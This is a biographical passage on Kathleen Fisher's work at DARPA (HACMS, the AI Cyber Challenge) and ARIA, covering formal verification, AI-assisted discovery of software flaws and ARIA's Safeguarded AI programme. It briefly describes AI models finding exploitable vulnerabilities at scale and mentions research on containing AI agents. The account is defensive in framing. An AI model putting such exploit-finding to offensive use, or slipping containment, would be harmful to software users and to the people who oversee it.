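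The Red Team's final report, quoted by Cofer and colleagues, concluded that the vehicles resisted "most forms of attack" to a degree rare even in systems already in service. The team found no memory corruption or breaches of isolation in the verified components it assessed in the last phase. These conclusions are more careful than DARPA's 2025 statement that a proof of correct behaviour "implies someone cannot hack it".

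### Effort, later use and the award

The seL4 team spent two person-years designing and writing about 10,000 lines of code, another 11 proving them correct, and nine more on its proof tools. The proof is about 480,000 lines long. CompCert took three person-years. Fisher and her colleagues did not think that anyone would ever verify all software to this standard. They recommended verifying the parts on which everything else depends, such as kernels and compilers, and using them in many systems. They also suggested that the cost would look more reasonable if companies had to pay for the damage their faulty software caused.

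In Phase 3 the researchers studied how to use the tools on other military systems, including ground robots, self-driving kits for trucks, ship controls and satellites. Every study produced a report, but only some produced working software. DARPA later wrote that it had successfully applied the tools to satellites and convoy trucks, but it did not give test results like those for the aircraft. The quadcopter's autopilot is free to use but has not spread widely. In *DARPA’s HACMS Program*, Fisher wrote that the programme's success led to a clause in a US defence act directing the Department of Defense to study HACMS's methods.

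Fisher, Launchbury and Richards jointly received DARPA's "Game Changer" award in 2023 for these uses and for the example HACMS set. DARPA presents the award every year, according to seL4's developers. The attack tests are better evidence of what HACMS achieved, because the award is DARPA's judgement of its own work and Fisher was one of its office directors at the time.

### PPAML

Fisher's other main programme in her first term was Probabilistic Programming for Advancing Machine Learning (PPAML), which began in 2013. At that time, someone building a statistical model often had to write both the model and a special algorithm to fit it to the data. A probabilistic programming language separates the two jobs. To rank chess players, for example, a programmer writes that each player has a hidden level of skill, that performance varies around it from game to game, and that the better performance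 wins. Given a list of results, the language's inference engine infers each player's likely skill. To allow for the advantage of playing white, the programmer can add a line to the model without changing the engine.

PPAML paid research teams to develop probabilistic programming languages and faster engines for them, and gave the teams common problems so that DARPA could compare their results. The languages it supported included Figaro and Anglican. Fisher left about a year after the programme began, so most of the work took place under her successors. Probabilistic programming became a useful tool for specialists, but neural networks came to dominate machine learning.

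### Running I2O

When Fisher returned to DARPA, her programme managers chose the research teams and judged their work, which she had previously done herself. According to DARPA's description of the post under Launchbury, an office director sets the office's strategy, recruits the managers, and works with them to develop new programmes and get the results into use. Fisher therefore mostly influenced the choice of people and problems.

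According to ARIA, Fisher oversaw a $500 million portfolio at I2O, with more than 50 programmes and more than 20 managers. Nobody could personally direct the research in 50 programmes, and she inherited some of them from earlier directors, so she should not get credit for all their results.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The best-known project of Fisher's directorship was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that DARPA launched in 2023 with $29.5 million in prizes. Teams had to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. Perri Adams launched the challenge as programme manager and Andrew Carney managed it through the final, although ARIA calls it Fisher's.

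The challenge dealt directly with old code, which HACMS had replaced or isolated. In Darktrace's *'A world where software vulnerabilities are the exception'*, Fisher gave the "massive technical debt" in existing software as the motivation. She argued that there is far too much old code for people to examine, and that finding flaws is not enough if nobody repairs them. She was thinking particularly of critical infrastructure such as water and power, where many operators are short of money. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike had disabled millions of Windows computers, grounding flights and postponing medical appointments. Fisher pointed out that an enemy inside those systems could deliberately cause the same disruption.

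Fisher had complained that the industry merely patches holes after the fact, and the challenge was a way to patch them faster, so it marked a change of emphasis. The two positions are compatible, because better methods for new software do not fix code already in use, such as the code that runs a waterworks. Fisher did not expect AI to solve the whole problem, and said there was "no such thing as perfect security".

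Nearly 40 teams entered the semi-final, held at DEF CON in August 2024. They worked on copies of real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. DARPA built a mock city around the contest to show visitors what an attack on a city's utilities might do. Seven teams each won $2 million and got a year to improve their systems.

In the August 2025 final, the seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted, and supplied 11 patches for such flaws. The average cost was about $152 per task. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize.

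The planted flaws are useful for measuring performance because the organisers know where they all are and can count how many the systems missed. Nobody knows how many real flaws the systems missed, but the ones they found are better evidence that the systems would be useful outside a competition, because nobody had designed those flaws to be found. The cost figure is per task rather than per successful repair, so it understates the cost of each patch. It is still very little compared with the wages of a security expert who might spend days on the same code.

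### Resilient Software Systems

Fisher also led I2O's Resilient Software Systems initiative, which tried to move formal methods from the laboratory into ordinary military engineering. It drew on several programmes that followed HACMS. One of them, SafeDocs, developed tools for building verified parsers, the kind of software Fisher had worked on at AT&T. Another, PROVERS, is meant to help engineers without specialist training design software that is easy to verify, and to reduce the work of repairing a proof when the code changes.

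In its 2025 account, DARPA presents the technology as ready for use across nearly all military systems, but concedes that some of the methods require a lot of expertise, that training takes time and that the tools are less polished than ordinary ones. Boeing's engineers had managed to use the technology on the helicopter with some help from the researchers. Whether thousands of other contractors would use it without that help depended largely on whether the Department of Defense required them to.

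## Leading ARIA and speaking on AI and software security

After leaving DARPA in 2025, Fisher ran RAND's cybersecurity initiative for a few months. She gave the fullest account of her views from that time in an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, released on 24 December 2025. Byron Cook, a vice president at Amazon who leads its work on formal methods, joined her. The two agreed about almost everything, and Cook could say which of the ideas Amazon already used.

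### The case for proof

Fisher told The Cognitive Revolution that AI helps attackers at every stage of a cyberattack and at every level of skill. Beginners can do more, experts work faster, and everyone can attack more targets at once. Some of her colleagues, who are among the best in the world at working out how a program functions without its source code, were shocked by how good the AI tools had become.

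She compared today's software to a house with its doors and windows wide open. She wanted people to shut and lock the doors, but perfect security would be the wrong goal, because anyone who lost the keys to a house that nobody could break into would have to buy a new house.

Later evidence has supported her account of the attackers. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Nora Ammann, who runs an ARIA programme on AI and formal methods, described thousands of flaws that Anthropic's models had reportedly found since then. They included one in the Linux kernel that dated from 2003 and one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A short script told the model to read each file, look for something exploitable and check that the attack worked, and experts gave a little guidance.

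Defenders can use the same models, and Fisher cited the AI Cyber Challenge as evidence that AI can find and repair flaws quickly. Ammann thinks this is worth doing but not enough. Each patch fixes only one flaw, and defenders still have to install it, often on old systems that cannot easily be switched off, which gives attackers time to exploit the flaw.

Formal methods can rule out a whole class of flaws. Fisher pointed out that many programmers already use them without knowing it. Java's type checker proves that a program will never try to add a number to a function, which is a weak guarantee but takes almost no effort. A full proof of correctness, like CompCert's, gives a very strong guarantee but takes experts a great deal of work. Memory safety lies between the two. Rust provides it but C does not, so DARPA has a programme, TRACTOR, to translate old C code into Rust automatically. Fisher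 advised matching the effort to the importance of the code.

The main obstacle is cost, as seL4 had shown. Fisher expected AI to bring it down, because proofs are hard to find but easy to check. Consider a program that copies a message of `n` bytes into a space with room for 100, numbered 0 to 99:

```
i = 0
while i < n and i < 100:
    space[i] = message[i]
    i = i + 1
```

To prove that it never writes outside the space, one needs a statement that stays true however many times the loop runs. Computer scientists call this an inductive invariant. Here it is

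0 ≤ i ≤ 100

The statement is true at the start, when `i` is 0. The loop runs again only if `i` is below 100, so the program writes to a position between 0 and 99. Adding 1 then makes `i` at most 100, so the statement is still true, however long the message is.

A simple program can check each of those steps. Finding the invariant is easy in this example, but in real code it used to take a specialist. Cook said AI models had become very good at it. The checker rejects every faulty proof, so the result is reliable even if the model guesses wrong many times.

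Fisher added that developers could use the checker to train better models. There are few formal proofs for a model to learn from, but developers can have the model generate new ones and keep those the checker accepts. She later told ARIA that AI will speed up science most in fields where people can tell immediately whether an answer is right, such as mathematics and computer science.

She also wanted a good public benchmark for the security of AI-written code, so that AI companies would compete to make their models' code more secure. If models were going to write much of the world's software, she saw no reason for it not to be memory-safe.

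Fisher said that whether anyone would replace the old code was "a question of motivation more than a question for technology". Attacks had been getting worse for 20 years and society had put up with it, but organisations had repaired their software before the year 2000, when programs that stored years as two digits were about to fail. She thought that with a similar effort now, hardware and people could become the source of almost all the remaining vulnerabilities.

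### What AI can prove so far

There is now good evidence that AI can find proofs about real software. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications. Ordinary AI models produced verified code for 82 per cent of the tasks in one proof language, 44 per cent in another and 27 per cent in a third. In 2026 a team used a general-purpose model to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in the proof language Lean. They proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original. Ammann still considers it an open question whether AI can do this for critical industrial software at the scale and speed that would matter.

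Deciding what to prove is harder to automate. Cook's example was a common rule that a company must encrypt all "data at rest". Someone has to decide which kinds of encryption are good enough, and whether data is at rest if it circulates in a network without reaching a disk. The zlib property leaves a lot out, since taken alone it would also be true of a program that never made any file smaller.

AI can draft a specification, but a proof checker can't check whether the draft matches what people meant. Amazon has run into this problem with a product that checks chatbots' answers against written rules, such as a company's leave policy. A model translates the text into logic several times, and a theorem prover checks whether the translations agree. Amazon advertises accuracy of up to 99 per cent. The translations could all contain the same misunderstanding, so agreement between them is weaker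 evidence than a proof.

Every proof also rests on assumptions, which Fisher compared to assuming that the air in a room will not suddenly rush into one corner. The comparison fits assumptions about physics better than assumptions about hardware or users, because attackers look for assumptions that fail.

Proofs also need maintenance because most software changes constantly. Cook said that renaming a variable can keep a proof search that once took three seconds from ever finishing. According to Fisher, tools can sometimes update a proof automatically when a change does not affect the proof's main argument.

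So far, AI has helped more with finding proofs than with deciding what to prove. Fisher's argument is therefore strongest for faults such as memory errors, where the specification is much the same for every program, and weaker for software whose owners disagree about what it should do.

### The appointment at ARIA

In June 2025 Ilan Gur announced that he would step down as ARIA's chief executive, and said there was "no better time" to find a successor (ARIA, 2025). The agency received 314 applications. ARIA called Fisher the standout candidate and said it chose her mainly because she had created HACMS, managed a portfolio of programmes much like ARIA's own, and brought large groups of people together around a problem, as in the AI Cyber Challenge.

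Fisher's experience fit what ARIA needed. By November 2025 the agency had recruited 16 Programme Directors, launched nine programmes and committed over £400 million. Its next task was to get the results into use, and Fisher told Lewin that this would be her focus. Chemistry World reported that the government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, called the appointment "fantastic".

Fisher would also have more money to spend than Gur. ARIA had not spent all of its initial £800 million, but the government promised it "at least £1 billion" over the four years to 2030. Lewin gives a figure of £1.22 billion for 2027 to 2030.

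The press wondered whether ARIA would turn towards defence. Times Higher Education noted that Fisher had run military programmes and that ministers were already pushing the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, towards defence. It also described both of her early DARPA programmes as cybersecurity projects that protected military assets, although PPAML was about machine learning. The magazine quoted ARIA's assurance that its mission "stays the same", but this came from ARIA's announcement of the appointment and was a general promise of continuity, not an answer to the question about defence.

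ARIA's decisions since then show no such turn. None of the research areas it announced in August 2026 is about weapons or defence. It has put more money into cybersecurity, and armed forces could use the results, but the agency says this work is meant to protect things like power grids, phones and hospital records.

### Changes under Fisher

Fisher's clearest innovation is the "impact maximisation plan", which she asks every Programme Director to write. ARIA's programmes are temporary, so someone else has to take over the work when they end. The plan should say who that might be, why they would want the results, and how the science could become something people use. Fisher wants to get more research across the "valley of death", where promising results fail because nobody turns them into a product. She insists that the plans are not "tick-box exercises", but it won't be clear whether they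 work until the programmes end.

She has also defended ARIA's fixed terms for Programme Directors, a practice she inherited. Directors normally serve three years, with a possible extension of two. "A fixed term is an invitation to be bold," she said in ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), adding that she had learned this at DARPA. A director may leave just as the work becomes most useful, but ARIA says that it designs programmes to continue after their founders leave, and that new directors bring new contacts and ideas.

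Fisher also defended ARIA's readiness to cut failing work. She does not mind if a programme misses its goal, as long as people learn something from it. Her example was a DARPA attempt to make synthetic blood. The programme manager saw that it would not work, but realised that the same technology might produce vaccines faster, and gave a little money to Moderna, a Massachusetts company. One success is weak evidence of how often failed programmes lead to something useful, and many other people and funders helped to develop mRNA vaccines.

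In August 2026 Fisher reorganised ARIA's "opportunity spaces", the broad areas in which it looks for breakthroughs. She told The Sociable that seven new areas would combine the previous 14. The new areas include brain interfaces, manufacturing, climate, and trust between people and machines. In ARIA's *Opportunity spaces*, she explained that directors working in supposedly separate areas kept arriving at the same technologies and engineering problems. Existing programmes would continue as planned.

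Until then, new directors had spent their first months defining an area before they could design a programme. The next group, due to start in May 2027, can begin designing programmes immediately, which saves useful time in a three-year term. The agency now chooses the areas instead of the directors, although areas as wide as "Adaptive Machines" still give directors a wide choice of programmes.

### Safeguarded AI

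Safeguarded AI is the ARIA programme closest to Fisher's own field. It has a budget of £59 million and aims to combine the flexibility of AI with the guarantees of formal methods. The programme turned towards cybersecurity in 2026, but it had begun to change course before Fisher arrived.

David Dalrymple, known as davidad, was its first director. He planned to build mathematical tools, develop specialised AI systems that could use them, and apply both to systems such as electricity grids and supply chains. For instance, an AI system might propose a plan for running a grid, along with a proof that the plan would not overload any line. The operator could check the proof without trusting the AI.

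ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced the first change on 28 November, while Gur was still in charge. Dalrymple dropped the specialised AI systems because, according to ARIA, general-purpose models were improving so fast that it made more sense to build better tools for them. ARIA had named Fisher as its next chief executive nine days before the announcement, but she did not start until February.

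According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency then cancelled a planned second round of funding for applications such as grids and moved that part of the programme to cybersecurity. ARIA had based the original plan on the assumption that the most dangerous AI systems might not become openly available, and it concluded that this was wrong. Its notice dates the November decision to "late last year", so the cancellation came in 2026, possibly shortly before Fisher took over.

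By the end of April, Dalrymple had handed the programme to Ammann and become its technical adviser. Ammann had worked on it since before it began and, according to ARIA, had effectively been running it with Dalrymple. Fisher interviewed them both about the handover. ARIA published a revised plan in May, and Ammann invited teams to apply for £20 million to verify important software with the help of AI. The teams work in eight-week sprints, and an independent red team attacks what they build in each sprint, much as in HACMS.

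ARIA's *Insights* reports that the agency was backing eight projects with £22 million by November 2026. The projects range from protecting the code on millions of Android devices to containing AI agents. Fisher had told The Cognitive Revolution that formal methods could help confine even a "super aggressive AI". Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists a further deadline for proposals on 31 October, with £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team.

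The new direction fits Fisher's views closely, and she led the agency when it chose these projects. However, Dalrymple and Ammann did most of the design work on the programme, and the documents do not show that she proposed the move to cybersecurity.

### The House of Lords hearing

The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee questioned Fisher, the only witness, on 8 September 2026. Paul Drayson, a former science minister, asked why most of ARIA's "activation partners" were American. Activation partners help ARIA's researchers turn their work into products and companies, some by investing and others by giving practical help. One partner, Amodo Design, went through three versions of a battery for sensors in Greenland in three months. Fisher said this would otherwise have taken at least 18 months.

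Drayson feared that the partners would become "acquisition partners", who would help foreign investors take the best of what British taxpayers had paid for. Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026) reports Fisher's answer that the American investors knew how to build world-class companies, and that ARIA required them to set up operations in Britain and invest all the money there. She thought it mattered more that a young company "doesn't die" than where its investment came from.

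Fisher's answer deals with companies that fail for lack of money or expertise. Drayson was more worried about companies that succeed and then leave, a problem a Lords report had documented the year before. A rule about where partners invest does not stop a company from later moving abroad or selling itself to a foreign buyer. Fisher did not consider this a huge risk, and said that keeping companies in Britain was a job for the country's "entire ecosystem", not ARIA alone. That is reasonable, since ARIA controls neither taxes nor the stock market, but it leaves much of Drayson's objection unanswered.

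She was more willing to concede that ARIA spends too much of its money in and around London, Oxford and Cambridge. "We are not where we want to be," she said, and told the committee that the agency was changing its hiring to improve this.

The hearing came a day after Matt Clifford resigned as ARIA's chair. The MP Chi Onwurah had called his staying on while working for Anthropic a "clear conflict of interest". Jones (2026), in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, reported that he would remain until 6 November while the government looked for a replacement. Fisher told the Lords that she understood the concern, that ARIA had played no part in the decision, and that its chair must not have conflicts of interest that interfere with the agency's work.

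Asked to compare her two employers, Fisher said that ARIA "still has to prove its existence", which DARPA has done over almost 70 years. ARIA also depends on UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public research funder, for the basic science and long-term facilities that its programmes use. She nevertheless believed that ARIA was on track for the same kind of success with a fraction of DARPA's budget. Its early results include new companies and NHS trials of brain-computer interfaces, but it has had less than four years, compared with the decades DARPA had to produce the work that made it famous.
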